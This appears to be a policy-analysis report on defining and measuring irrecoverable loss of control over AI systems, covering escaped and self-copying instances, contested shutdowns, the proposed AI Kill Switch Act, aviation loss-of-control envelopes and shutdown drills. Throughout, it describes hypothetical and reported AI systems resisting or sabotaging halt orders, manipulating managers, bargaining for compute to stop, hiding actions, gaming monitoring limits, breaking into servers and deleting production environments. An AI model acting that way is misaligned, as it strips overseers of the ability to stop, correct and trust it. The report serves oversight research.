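If only the company's responses count, it cannot regain control over the stolen copy of its model at any price. Paying the thieves would not help because, unlike pirates returning a ship, they could hand over the model and keep a copy. If everybody's responses count, control was never lost, because the thieves have it. Neither verdict suits a public register very well. It might be better to count the responses of anyone who holds the system lawfully and is accountable for what it does, which would exclude the thieves. Control was also divided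 in the Hugging Face breach, since only OpenAI could halt the agents.

The unreliable halt is recoverable under all three definitions, because waiting a day and trying again costs almost nothing and works 95% of the time. But the 14-day rule that combined the insurer's failures also combines some of these. About half of the failures are followed by another within 14 days, which leaves about nine separate losses a year, and 4% to 5% of those last longer than 30 days. The operator would therefore record an irrecoverable loss every two or three years, even though its halt order had never failed for more than a few days in a row.

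The two cases are easier to tell apart over a fixed period, such as 90 days. The insurer's fault is active three days in every seven, while the halt order fails about one day in 20. A definition could treat control as absent for the whole period if it fails on more than 10% of days, which corresponds to a p of 90%.

### What the remaining copies can do

By day 9, the operator in the running example had stopped 99.6% of the copies. If the definition set recovery at 99%, the operator would count as having recovered control.

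This would be a mistake if the remaining copies could multiply. Suppose they start to do so on day 9, growing by 10% a day, and nobody finds any of them. Four copies become 1,000 in 58 days, so the system is back to its original size on day 67. At this growth rate, stopping 96% of the copies sets the system back by 34 days, stopping 99.6% sets it back by 58, and each further tenfold cut in the number of remaining copies adds 24. When a system can copy itself, the share of copies stopped therefore shows how much time the operator has gained. If the copies doubled every day, stopping 99.6% would gain only eight days.

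The share of copies stopped also depends on how many there were to begin with. If four copies remain, an operator that started with ten has stopped 60% of them, and one that started with a million has stopped 99.9996%, but the public faces the same four copies. The operator must know the total to calculate the share correctly. If the four have already made 20 copies on machines that nobody has found, 24 copies are still running and the announced share is too high.

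A rule based on the share of copies stopped works when every copy does the same amount of harm and none can multiply. If 1,000 copies of a customer-service chatbot are giving out wrong refunds, stopping 996 of them ends 99.6% of the harm.

The alternative is a capability rule, under which control returns once the remaining copies can no longer do certain things, such as copy themselves, obtain money or computing power, or act on other people's systems. The two rules compare as follows:

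| Still running, out of 1,000 | Share rule at 99% | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 copies on machines with no network | Recovered | Recovered |
| 4 copies with internet access and money to rent servers | Recovered | Not recovered |
| 50 copies on machines with no network | Not recovered | Recovered |

The capability rule gives the more sensible answer in the second and third rows, but it is harder to apply because someone has to judge what a missing copy can do. The operator holds 996 stopped copies with the same file of numbers and can test in a laboratory whether they can copy themselves. But it cannot learn from them what the missing four can access, which might be an idle laptop or a cloud account with a valid credit card. The answer can also change after the case is closed, for instance if somebody connects the laptop to the internet.

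The operator should have to show where each remaining copy is and what it can reach. Until it does, the definition should treat every missing copy as capable of acting. This rule is strict because nobody can rule out that an idle copy on an unknown server will become active.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Both rules treat control as power over a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states.

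Under these conditions, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever people do, and nobody who plays fairly controls whether they win the lottery, because they can't win reliably. The conditions also help in judging whether a halt shows control. If a job would finish by itself at six o'clock and the operator orders it to stop at one minute to six, its stopping is almost no evidence of control.

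The paper lists four conditions people must meet to be in control. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough "variety", a cybernetics term for the capacity to deal with whatever obstacles arise. And the goals of the parts they rely on must fit their own. In the running example, the operator knows what it wants and can act, but lacks variety because the copies have more places to hide than the operator can search.

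On this account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The operator failed for 200 days to stop every copy, but it may have kept serving its customers throughout. Similarly, a hospital whose scheduling system malfunctions may switch to paper and treat all its patients on time, keeping control of its work despite losing control of the software. The paper argues that control at this higher level is what matters, and that people can keep control of what they care about even without direct control over an AI system.

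The paper therefore argues against treating control as binary. A loss at one level need not spread to the levels above it, and one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. People can also lose some control to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence, which the paper says has long been possible.

Most of that argument is compatible with a yes-or-no verdict, however. A door can be locked to a visitor but open to a caretaker with a key, and the answer for each person is still yes or no. If control depends on who is exercising it and at what level, a definition has to name the people and the goal, and the test is then whether those people can achieve that goal. This is why the stolen model has two rows in the table above.

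Reliability is a matter of degree. The paper gives the example of equipment with a 95% uptime target, meaning that it should work within its specified conditions 95% of the time. But the paper does not define how reliable control has to be, and leaves this to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That is reasonable for a general theory, but counting cases requires a fixed threshold.

Counting things that vary by degree requires a cut-off. The US National Hurricane Center counts a storm as a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 74 miles per hour. A 75-mile-an-hour storm is not different in kind from a 73-mile-an-hour one, but a fixed line makes it possible to count the hurricanes in a year. Forecasters also publish the wind speed, so anyone who prefers a different line can recount. A register of losses of control could likewise record how many copies of the system remain, what they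 can do and how often the halt order works, alongside its verdict on whether control was lost.

An argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* supports drawing such a line. The paper argues that without a concept of control, we could not tell apart situations in which someone can steer a system towards their goals and those in which they can't. A cut-off makes this distinction for particular people and a particular goal. The paper is replying to social theorists who hold that nobody ever controls a political or social system from outside, and that outsiders can at most disturb it.

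When a definition uses a cut-off, cases close to it can be misclassified by chance. Suppose a halt order works 95% of the time and the definition requires 90%. An inspector who tests it 20 times has about a 1 in 13 chance of seeing fewer than 18 successes and wrongly concluding that the operator lacks control. More tests reduce the error, but hundreds of practice halts may be too disruptive for a system in use.

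### How aviation drew the line

Aircraft engineers had the same difficulty decades ago. In *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues cite data linking 59% of fatal aircraft accidents between 1997 and 2006 to loss of control, but they say the term had no definition precise enough for engineering analysis. Pilots generally reported a loss of control when the aircraft did not respond as they expected, so an inexperienced pilot might report one where an experienced pilot would not.

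In 2004 the engineers Wilborn and Foster proposed a numerical test. They plotted ten flight variables in pairs and drew a boundary, or envelope, around the region where each pair stays in normal flight. According to Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, in *Loss of Control in Flight*, the boundaries also allow for emergencies that the flight manuals foresee. The five envelopes are:

- Adverse aerodynamics, which plots the angle at which the wing meets the air against how far the aircraft is slipping sideways.
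- Unusual attitude, which plots how far the nose points up or down against how far the wings tilt. The limits are 25 degrees up, 10 degrees down and 45 degrees of tilt to either side.
- Structural integrity, which plots the load on the airframe against airspeed.
- Dynamic pitch control, which plots where the nose will be in one second, at its present rate of movement, against how hard the pilot is pushing or pulling.
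- Dynamic roll control, which does the same for the tilt of the wings.

The last two envelopes show whether the aircraft is moving with the pilot's commands or against them. An aircraft that leaves three or more envelopes has suffered a loss of control, and one that leaves exactly two is a borderline case. Normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, rarely take an aircraft outside more than one.

Wilborn and Foster used 24 sets of flight data from loss-of-control incidents, assembled by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry. Percentages reported by Kwatny and colleagues imply that 11 incidents began with a stall, 6 with a roll caused by sideslip, 3 with other rolls, 3 with the pilot's own over-corrections and 1 with a yaw, a swing of the nose to one side. Safety analysts had already classed all 24 as losses of control, so the rule partly reproduces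 their judgement in numbers. Wilborn and Foster claimed only that three envelopes "seems to be a good working definition".

Macedo and colleagues tested how well the rule matches pilots' experience. Six pilots flew a total of 108 runs in a simulated Boeing 777 with faults such as a failed engine, a weakened elevator and ice on the wings. After each run, the pilot rated the aircraft on a standard ten-point scale, where 8 or 9 means that control was under threat and 10 that it was lost. The researchers sorted both the ratings and the envelope counts into three classes (normal, borderline and lost) and found a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

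The gap was clearest in the runs with ice. Some pilots judged that they had lost control of the iced aircraft or were close to it, but in most of these runs the aircraft left only one envelope, which counts as normal. Macedo and colleagues suggest this happened because the envelopes assume an undamaged aircraft and do not account for how hard the pilot has to work to stay inside them. The test was also limited because most runs were uneventful, which left few losses on which to compare the two methods. In addition, the pilots were told to hold a given speed and angle, which kept them inside two of the five envelopes almost automatically.

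Other critics object to what the rule leaves out. Kwatny and colleagues say it helps investigators identify when an aircraft was first upset and when its pilot lost control, but doesn't explain how either happened, so it cannot predict how ice or a jammed control surface would affect an aircraft's vulnerability. Bromfield and Landry (2019), in *Loss of Control In Flight*, add that the rule measures only outputs, which are of little use for deciding how to intervene.

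The envelopes also measure only whether control is lost, and official definitions disagree on whether the loss must be permanent. Of the four definitions Bromfield and Landry compare, the International Air Transport Association's requires an "unrecoverable deviation from the intended flight path", but the European aviation regulator's has no such condition. Bromfield and Landry argue for treating loss of control as a recoverable event, because investigators would otherwise ignore every case in which the crew saved the aircraft.

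In their account, a crew can recover only if it recognises the problem, understands the state of the aircraft and its automation, and applies a suitable recovery method. The aircraft must also have enough height and enough control authority, meaning that its controls can still produce the necessary movement. If two aircraft are in the same stall, one at 10,000 metres and the other at 100, both have left the same envelopes and so have the same count, but only the higher one has time to recover.

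Kwatny and colleagues draw a similar distinction mathematically. They define a "safe set" within the envelope, the region from which some available control can keep the aircraft inside the envelope indefinitely. An aircraft inside the envelope but outside the safe set is like the car that is too close to the cliff to stop, and in a strict sense it is already out of control. A recovery manoeuvre may still bring it back later, so an aircraft can be "out of control and yet recoverable".

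A definition for AI could copy this division, using envelopes to determine whether control is lost and then one of the three kinds of definition to determine whether the loss is irrecoverable.

### Envelopes for an AI system

Nobody has drawn such envelopes for AI, but *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the material. It lists 12 observable traces that a system operating outside human control might leave, based on interviews with 14 specialists in AI and security and a review of research on open-source intelligence, the gathering of evidence from public sources. The traces include unexpected connections or copies on outside infrastructure, traffic to companies that sell access to advanced models, and plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing.

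Five envelopes along these lines might be:

| Envelope | What an observer would compare |
|---|---|
| Copies | Copies found running, and copies on the operator's inventory |
| Connections | Outside connections the system opens, and those the operator has approved |
| Resources | Computing power and money the system uses, and its allowance |
| Response to orders | Orders people give, and what the system does within a set time |
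| Reporting | What the system reports doing, and what independent logs show |

The fourth envelope is the nearest equivalent of the two dynamic envelopes in aviation, because it compares a command with its effect. In the running example, the 40 escaped copies leave at least three envelopes within the first hour. They run in places not recorded in the inventory, use unapproved connections and ignore the halt order. Under the three-envelope rule, control is lost. On day 10 the last four copies are still outside the same three envelopes, so control still counts as lost even though the other copies have been stopped. The insurer's claims system leaves one envelope at most, because it disobeys instructions about claims but shuts down on request.

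Some damaging incidents would hardly count as lost control under this definition. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours. Unless the agent disobeyed an order, hid what it had done or exceeded its permissions, it may have stayed inside every envelope. This is acceptable in a definition of lost control, as long as readers do not take a low count to mean that little harm was done.

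The limits would be much harder to set than in aviation, where the boundaries describe how airliners fly in normal service. An agent's normal use of computing power may change with every new model or task. There is also no equivalent of the 24 flight records for testing a threshold. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world loss of control, and the few incidents since then are probably not enough to show whether three envelopes is a better cut-off than two. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting unexpected connections and copies as hardly feasible from public sources but highly feasible with a regulator's access, so an outside observer and a regulator could reach different counts for the same system.

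The simulator tests suggest the measure should include the people as well as the machine. Macedo and colleagues recommend adding a measure of the pilot's effort. For AI, it may be more useful to measure a lack of effort, because Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully, lose track of what they have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A sixth envelope could compare the share of important actions that a person reviews with the share that the operator's own rules require.

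Unlike an aircraft, a capable AI system might deliberately stay inside its envelopes if it had learned the limits. It could keep its spending just under the allowance, or open connections at the pace of a human employee. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as low-value evidence because a system can easily mimic human timing. Observers should therefore give more weight to measurements that the system cannot influence, such as a cloud provider's billing records or a building's electricity use.

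## Contested attempts at shutdown

A shutdown is contested when the system, its operator or another party opposes the attempt to halt the system. If the system keeps running, an observer has to work out whether people were unable to stop it, changed their minds or met resistance from other people.

### One halt order, five outcomes

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a system that prices freight, half of them at home and half in a data centre abroad. The system starts quoting absurd prices, and on 1 March the company orders it to halt. Five things might happen:

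- The system interferes and fails. It blocks the order, but staff at both sites cut the power and every copy stops within ten minutes.
- The system interferes and delays the halt. Staff need 40 days and $20 million to stop the last copy.
- The system persuades people to withdraw the order. On 2 March it convinces the managers that a halt would ruin the company, and they let it carry on.
- The host state refuses. The 100 copies at home stop at once, but the foreign government relies on the system and forbids the data centre to switch off the rest.
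- Staff wrongly report that the halt is complete. Three copies go on running until an auditor finds them on 10 May.

The table uses the same limits as before (30 days, $100 million and a 90% chance of success) and counts the 30 days from the halt order.

| Outcome | Time-bounded | Resource-bounded | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference fails | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
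| Interference delays the halt | Irrecoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable, if the method had a 90% chance of working |
| Managers withdraw the order | No answer | Recoverable | Recoverable, if someone would still order a halt |
| Host state refuses | Irrecoverable | No answer | Irrecoverable for the company, no loss for the host state |
| False report of a complete halt | Irrecoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable, because an audit would have found the copies |

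None of the definitions covers the system's failed attempt to stay on, although it may be the most useful warning of the five. The company had full control of the system, but the next version might try harder to avoid shutdown.

The time-bounded definition doesn't specify whether the time limit keeps running after an order is withdrawn, so it doesn't determine how to classify this case. If the time limit stops running, the loss lasted one day. If it keeps running, the loss becomes irrecoverable on 31 March, even though the managers could perhaps end it with another order.

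Managers can also have good reasons to withdraw an order. If the system correctly points out that a halt would strand forty lorries of insulin, they are right to wait. A practical safeguard is to have someone who has had no contact with the system check its claims against other evidence and make the decision. If that person would also withdraw the order, the company has made a decision about a system it controls. If not, the system has probably manipulated the managers, and the time since the original order should keep counting.

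The resource-bounded definition cannot be applied to the foreign government's refusal because it is unclear what resources, if any, would reverse it. The government might agree in return for a trade concession, or it might not agree on any terms. The company could only find out by negotiating.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, have proposed rules for some of these situations. Their bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A 13 July draft of the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), published by Lieu's office, would require a company to keep the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The rules would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to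 develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

The government would not get a switch of its own or direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

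- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill counts interference even if it fails, so it covers the first outcome in the freight example, which all three kinds of definition miss. It also counts interference no matter who does it, so an employee who hides the shutdown password might qualify, as might a company that ignores an order.

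The bill is less clear about persuasion. A system that argues openly against a halt has arguably not interfered with anything. A system that lies to its managers may not meet the concealment condition either, because that condition refers to hiding something from a "mechanism", a word not normally used for a person.

The bill also does not define "lawful instruction" or "shut down". A customer who types "stop" into a chat window has given an instruction, but the drafters probably did not have this in mind. "Shut down" presumably means more than stopping the system from producing answers, since the bill lists that separately. But it cannot mean deleting the system, because a company under an emergency order must preserve the model file.

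In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone can stop it. If the freight system starts favouring the longest routes, the case qualifies even if an engineer fixes it within a minute. A software fault that disables the stop command does not qualify if the system does exactly what the company wants, because the system has no unintended goal. The company would still breach its duty to keep a working shutdown capability. The bill gives four examples, including a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure and one that gains unauthorised access to its own model file, but a case can qualify without resembling any of them.

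This definition is therefore a poor way to count irrecoverable losses, but its drafters needed a trigger for government action. Officials who waited until a loss was irrecoverable could no longer order anything useful.

### The exclusion for tests

None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points out in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that experiments have found models interfering with shutdown in some runs. If every such result were a reportable incident, companies would have a reason to run fewer experiments.

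But the exclusion may also mean the bill does not cover the case that prompted it. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a breach, and notes that the Hugging Face breach involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

Whether the break-in was part of the test is open to reasonable argument. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. On that reading, the test ended when the agents got out, and the rest was an incident. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so a company could argue that everything its agents did while pursuing the test was part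 of it. Separately, the model was unreleased, and the rules may not cover a company for a system it has not yet offered to anyone.

A definition of irrecoverable loss can avoid this problem by ignoring how a loss began. Interference that testers provoke and contain is then evidence about the system rather than a loss of control. It becomes a loss once copies of the system are running where the testers cannot stop them, even if the testers never intended that.

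### Deadlines in the bill, and its prospects

Anadolu Agency reports that a company would have to act on an emergency order "as soon as practicable". In the draft, that phrase applies to preserving the model file, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order. The draft sets no deadline for the halt itself, although a company can't truthfully confirm a halt before completing it. The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into the order.

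A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. With a 72-hour limit for regaining control, a loss could become irrecoverable 12 days before the company had to report it to the government.

The Secretary's first order might not be to halt the system, because the order would have to be proportionate to the incident and the rules could provide for gradual steps, such as slowing the system down or disabling one of its functions. If the clock starts only when someone first orders the system to stop, a week of milder measures before that doesn't count towards the time limit. It would be better to start the clock at the first emergency order of any kind.

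As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress started in January.

A rival proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let companies decide when to use it. Its sponsor, the Republican senator John Kennedy, tried to fast-track it on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended rule might cover search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but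 Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

The Kill Switch Act has gaps, but it is more specific than two other proposals about when officials could act. In November, recommendations published by California's governor and the outline of a federal SAFE AI Act both included emergency powers to stop dangerous systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that their triggers, an "emergency" in one and a "serious and immediate danger" in the other, depend on judgement rather than measurement.

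### Counting attempts and counting outcomes

A register of contested shutdowns could count every attempt to interfere, every halt that fails, or some combination of the two. Suppose a company orders 1,000 halts in a year, each with a deadline of one hour. Its system interferes with 20 of them, but staff still stop it within the hour in 18 of those cases. Another 5 halts miss the deadline because of ordinary faults, such as a broken network link. The register would show 20 cases if it counted attempts to interfere, 7 if it counted failed halts, and 2 if it counted only halts that had both.

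| What the register counts | Cases in the year |
|---|---|
| Interference, whatever the result | 20 |
| Missed deadline, whatever the cause | 7 |
| Interference that leads to a missed deadline | 2 |
| Either interference or a missed deadline | 25 |

The Kill Switch Act resembles the last row. Its first condition covers attempts and its second covers harmful outcomes, and meeting any one condition is enough. This suits a warning system, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed one.

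A register that counts only attempts is a poor guide to whether people are losing control. Suppose that in the following year a new version of the system interferes with only 10 halts but delays 5 of them past the deadline. Attempts have halved, but successful ones have risen from 2 to 5, so the company's control has got worse.

The number of recorded attempts at interference also depends on how closely the company monitors the system. If its logs capture only 10 of 20 attempts, switching to complete logs would double the count without any change in the system. A missed shutdown deadline is easier to notice because the system is still running.

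Penalties could make this worse. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, two other members of the House, have a broader oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting. Her new version would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and would introduce civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. A company that has to pay for each failed attempt at interference it discovers has a reason to look less carefully. In aviation, by contrast, US regulators generally waive the penalty for pilots who accidentally break a rule and promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

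Counting only interference that leads to a missed deadline seems to match what people fear most, but it requires investigators to establish the cause of each failure, and a capable system might make its interference look like a broken network link. For irrecoverable loss, it is therefore safer to count every missed deadline, whatever the cause, and record the suspected cause beside each case. Failed attempts at interference belong in a separate list, which can help people estimate the chance that the next halt will work.

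### How hard people must try

A failed attempt to shut down an AI system does not show that people are unable to stop it unless the attempt was serious. One unanswered email to a hosting company, for example, is not enough.

Suppose an observer is 95% sure that a system is controllable, meaning that each halt order works 90% of the time, and assigns the remaining 5% to the possibility that no order will ever work. After one failed order, the observer should raise the probability that the system is uncontrollable to 34%. That probability rises to 84% after two failures and 98% after three.

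These figures assume that the attempts fail independently. If all three orders went through the same broken network link, the second and third failures provide no new information and the probability stays at 34%. A single failure of each of three different methods is therefore better evidence than many failures of one method.

A definition could list in advance the methods that a serious shutdown attempt must include, such as the ordinary stop command, cutting the power, cutting the network and cancelling the passwords and keys that the system uses. An operator that had tried only the stop command could not then declare the loss irrecoverable. If a method is plainly useless, the operator could explain why instead of trying it. For example, if thieves have copied a company's model, the company would not stop the copy by cutting its own power.

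But if a definition requires shutdown attempts, a half-hearted first attempt could make a later one harder, because some systems may resist only when people try to halt them. For such systems, it may be better to prepare all the methods and use them together, which provides only one piece of evidence but has the best chance of working.

### When people disagree about the order

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether the order stays in force during that review, but US appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider it.

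Suppose a court puts a six-month stay on an order to halt the freight system. Under a 30-day limit, the loss of control would count as irrecoverable on the thirtieth day, even if one command could stop every copy once the court allowed it. This is a good reason to pause the clock during the stay, because a legal delay doesn't show that people are unable to stop the system.

The opposing argument is that the system keeps running during a dispute. If four escaped copies grow by 10% a day, there will be about 70 after 30 days. Pausing the clock would leave those days out of the count, and a company that expected to miss the deadline could go to court to avoid it. A compromise would be to pause the clock only if the company first shows an independent inspector that the halt works, for example by stopping a random tenth of the copies.

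A counterfactual definition has less need for a time limit, but it must specify whether a halt that a court has forbidden still counts as an available response. Since available responses must be permitted, the response becomes winning the case and then halting the system. Whether control is recoverable then depends partly on how quickly the court rules, which seems wrong if the system would obey a halt command at once.

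Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $600 million for 30 days. This might persuade the company to comply, but it shouldn't count towards the cost limit, B, which covers only the cost of carrying out a halt.

Humans can disagree about whether a system should stop. If the government wants the freight system off and the company wants it on, the Kill Switch Act would let the government decide, whereas Kennedy's proposal would leave the decision to the company. If the system kept running, that would be a loss of control for the government under the first rule and a business decision under the second. Officials may also rely on unexpected laws for their authority. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

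Disagreements between countries over a shutdown are harder to resolve because neither side can overrule the other. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary fine an American company, but it would give the Secretary no authority over a foreign government that orders a data centre to keep running.

One way to separate these disputes from losses of control is to ask whether the system would stop if everyone with lawful authority over it agreed that it should. In the freight example it would, since the data centre could switch off its 100 copies in a minute. The register should therefore record that the company lost a dispute with a government. If the copies would keep running even with the government's help in stopping them, the case would be a loss of control over AI.

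This test has two weaknesses. People exposed to a dangerous system face the same danger whether nobody can stop it or one government won't. A system could also cause the disagreement, for example by persuading a minister that a rival country wants it shut down for commercial reasons, and so pass the test while keeping itself running. As with a withdrawn order, somebody should check the minister's reasons against evidence that did not come from the system.

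### Control regained through a concession

The owner of the ransomed ship got it back by paying the pirates, and the English courts treated the cargo as recoverable. People might also regain control over an AI system by making concessions to whoever is sheltering it or to the system itself.

Paying a data centre or a foreign government to switch off copies is an ordinary cost of recovery. If the host state in the freight example agreed to halt the system in return for $30 million, the loss would be recoverable under a $100 million limit.

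A system that agrees to halt in return for something may still be able to refuse next time, whereas pirates who release a ship give up their power over it. Suppose the freight system stops whenever the company promises it $5 million of extra computing time when it restarts. Twenty halts would cost $100 million, and the company could never halt the system on its own terms. All three kinds of definition could still classify each loss as recoverable, since every halt is quick, affordable and likely to work.

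What matters is whether the concession leaves people able to halt and correct the system afterwards. The following are four invented concessions, with the verdict this test would give:

| Concession to the system | Control regained? |
|---|---|
| A promise to keep a copy of the model file | Yes, if the next halt needs no new promise |
| A single grant of computing time, after which staff repair the stop command | Yes |
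| Computing time in return for every halt | No |
| A promise never to retrain it | No, because people can halt it but not correct it |

The first concession might require nothing extra of the company, since the Kill Switch Act already requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model file. Even so, the register should list a recovery only after the company has demonstrated a later halt without any bargain. If people made a promise, regained control and then broke the promise, that would also count as a recovery here, though it might be a poor idea if other systems learn not to trust such promises.

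### Checking that everything has stopped

An AI model has no single off button, and Axios notes that strong systems run across several computers. A report that a system has stopped is therefore accurate only if it has stopped on every one of them.

Inspecting a sample of machines is a weak check for remaining copies. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and 4 of them are still running a copy. An inspector who examines 1,000 at random has a 34% chance of finding at least one copy. A 95% chance would require examining about 5,300. Even inspecting all 10,000 would miss copies running elsewhere, such as the last four copies in the running example.

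Inspectors therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's list of machines. They could cancel every password and key that the system ever used, then watch for attempts to use them. This would expose a copy that still needs them, but not one that is idle or has obtained new ones. Inspectors also need to look for programs that the system started, because a scheduled task can keep changing prices after every copy of the model has stopped.

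Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to verify each halt through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is data that machines automatically send about their own operation. Because the list uses "or", officials could rely on telemetry alone, which would show nothing about a machine that isn't sending any. Verification would begin only after the company confirmed the halt, and it would have no deadline.

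A further clause could excuse a mistaken confirmation. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose the freight company confirms the halt on 1 March, an auditor finds the three remaining copies on 10 May, and staff stop them on 8 June. If a missed copy counts as a technical defect, the company has complied with the law, even though the copies ran for 99 days after the halt order.

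## Which definitions can be assessed before any loss happens

An operator that has never lost control of its system may want to know whether it could regain control if it lost it today, and how likely an irrecoverable loss is over the next year. Testing its recovery procedures can help answer the first question. The second also depends on how often the operator will lose control, which those tests don't measure.

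If an operator expects to lose control N times a year, and a fraction f of those losses would be irrecoverable, it should expect N × f irrecoverable losses a year. With one loss every two years and f at 2%, that is 0.01 a year, or one a century. Testing whether control is recoverable now gives information about f, but predicting a year's irrecoverable losses also requires N and a guess about how both numbers will change as the system grows and people come to depend on it.

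The counterfactual definition is best for testing present control, because it already concerns what would happen if somebody tried to regain control. The other two kinds describe a loss that has begun, so an official has to ask instead whether the operator would regain control within 30 days, or for less than $100 million, if it lost control today. The counterfactual definition is the least suitable for predictions, because a forecaster needs an event that somebody can check afterwards, and it is much easier to check that copies were still running after 30 days than that no response would have worked.

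| Evidence | Is control recoverable now? | How likely is an irrecoverable loss this year? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drills | Good evidence, for the conditions drilled | Little, because drills don't show how often losses begin |
| Cost estimates | Good evidence, if somebody has priced the whole response | Little |
| Hazard analysis | Finds ways a response could fail | Some, if each step has a credible probability |
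| Warning indicators | Show when to check again | Raise or lower an existing estimate |
| Expert forecasts | Little | The usual source, though hard to check |

### What a drill measures

In a shutdown drill, somebody orders a working system to stop and an independent party checks the result. Homeland Security News Wire, which calls this a "stand-down drill", recommends checking that the agent can no longer access any systems and is no longer doing anything. It argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure of both.

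An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and controls which actions the model can take. If the model replies that it has stopped but the harness still carries out the model's commands, the drill has failed. The checkers therefore need logs from the harness and from the systems the agent was using.

Drills also have to cover agents working together. In the Hugging Face breach, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an investigation by the nonprofit METR. If each agent stops 99.9% of the time when drilled alone, and failures are independent, the chance that all 1,200 stop is only about 30%. The chance could be even lower if the agents cooperate, since one that is still running might restart the others.

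A drill that begins with an engineer typing the stop command leaves out noticing the problem and finding someone with the authority to act, which may be the slowest steps. Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, says someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". An unannounced drill that starts with a planted fault would show whether staff hold a meeting before stopping the agent.

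Recovery requires correcting the system as well as halting it. An insurer whose claims system develops the same fault after every restart would still pass a weekly halt drill. To test correction, an inspector could pick a behaviour, give the engineers a week to remove it, and check a month later whether it had come back.

### What 300 successful drills show

If an operator runs 300 halt drills and every one succeeds, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A halt that fails on average once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of passing all 300 drills.

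The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which such a clean record would be surprising. If the drills are independent and each fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in 300 is

(1 − f)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when f is about 0.99%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of drills, gives nearly the same answer.

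| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Real emergencies are also evidence, and arguably better evidence than drills. The halt at AISI on 28 July went well, with staff beginning to review the agents' activity within minutes of the alert. But one success alone rules out only failure rates above 95%.

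The number of drills needed depends heavily on the required probability of success, p. With p at 90%, 29 straight successes are enough. With p at 99%, the operator needs 299, or 473 drills in total if one fails.

Drills also go out of date. An operator that runs one drill a day needs ten months to reach 300. If it replaces the model every two months, only about 60 of those drills apply to the version in use, and the limit for that version is about 5%. Drills that share a weakness also aren't independent. Stopping 300 copies on one afternoon through one control panel is closer to one drill than to 300.

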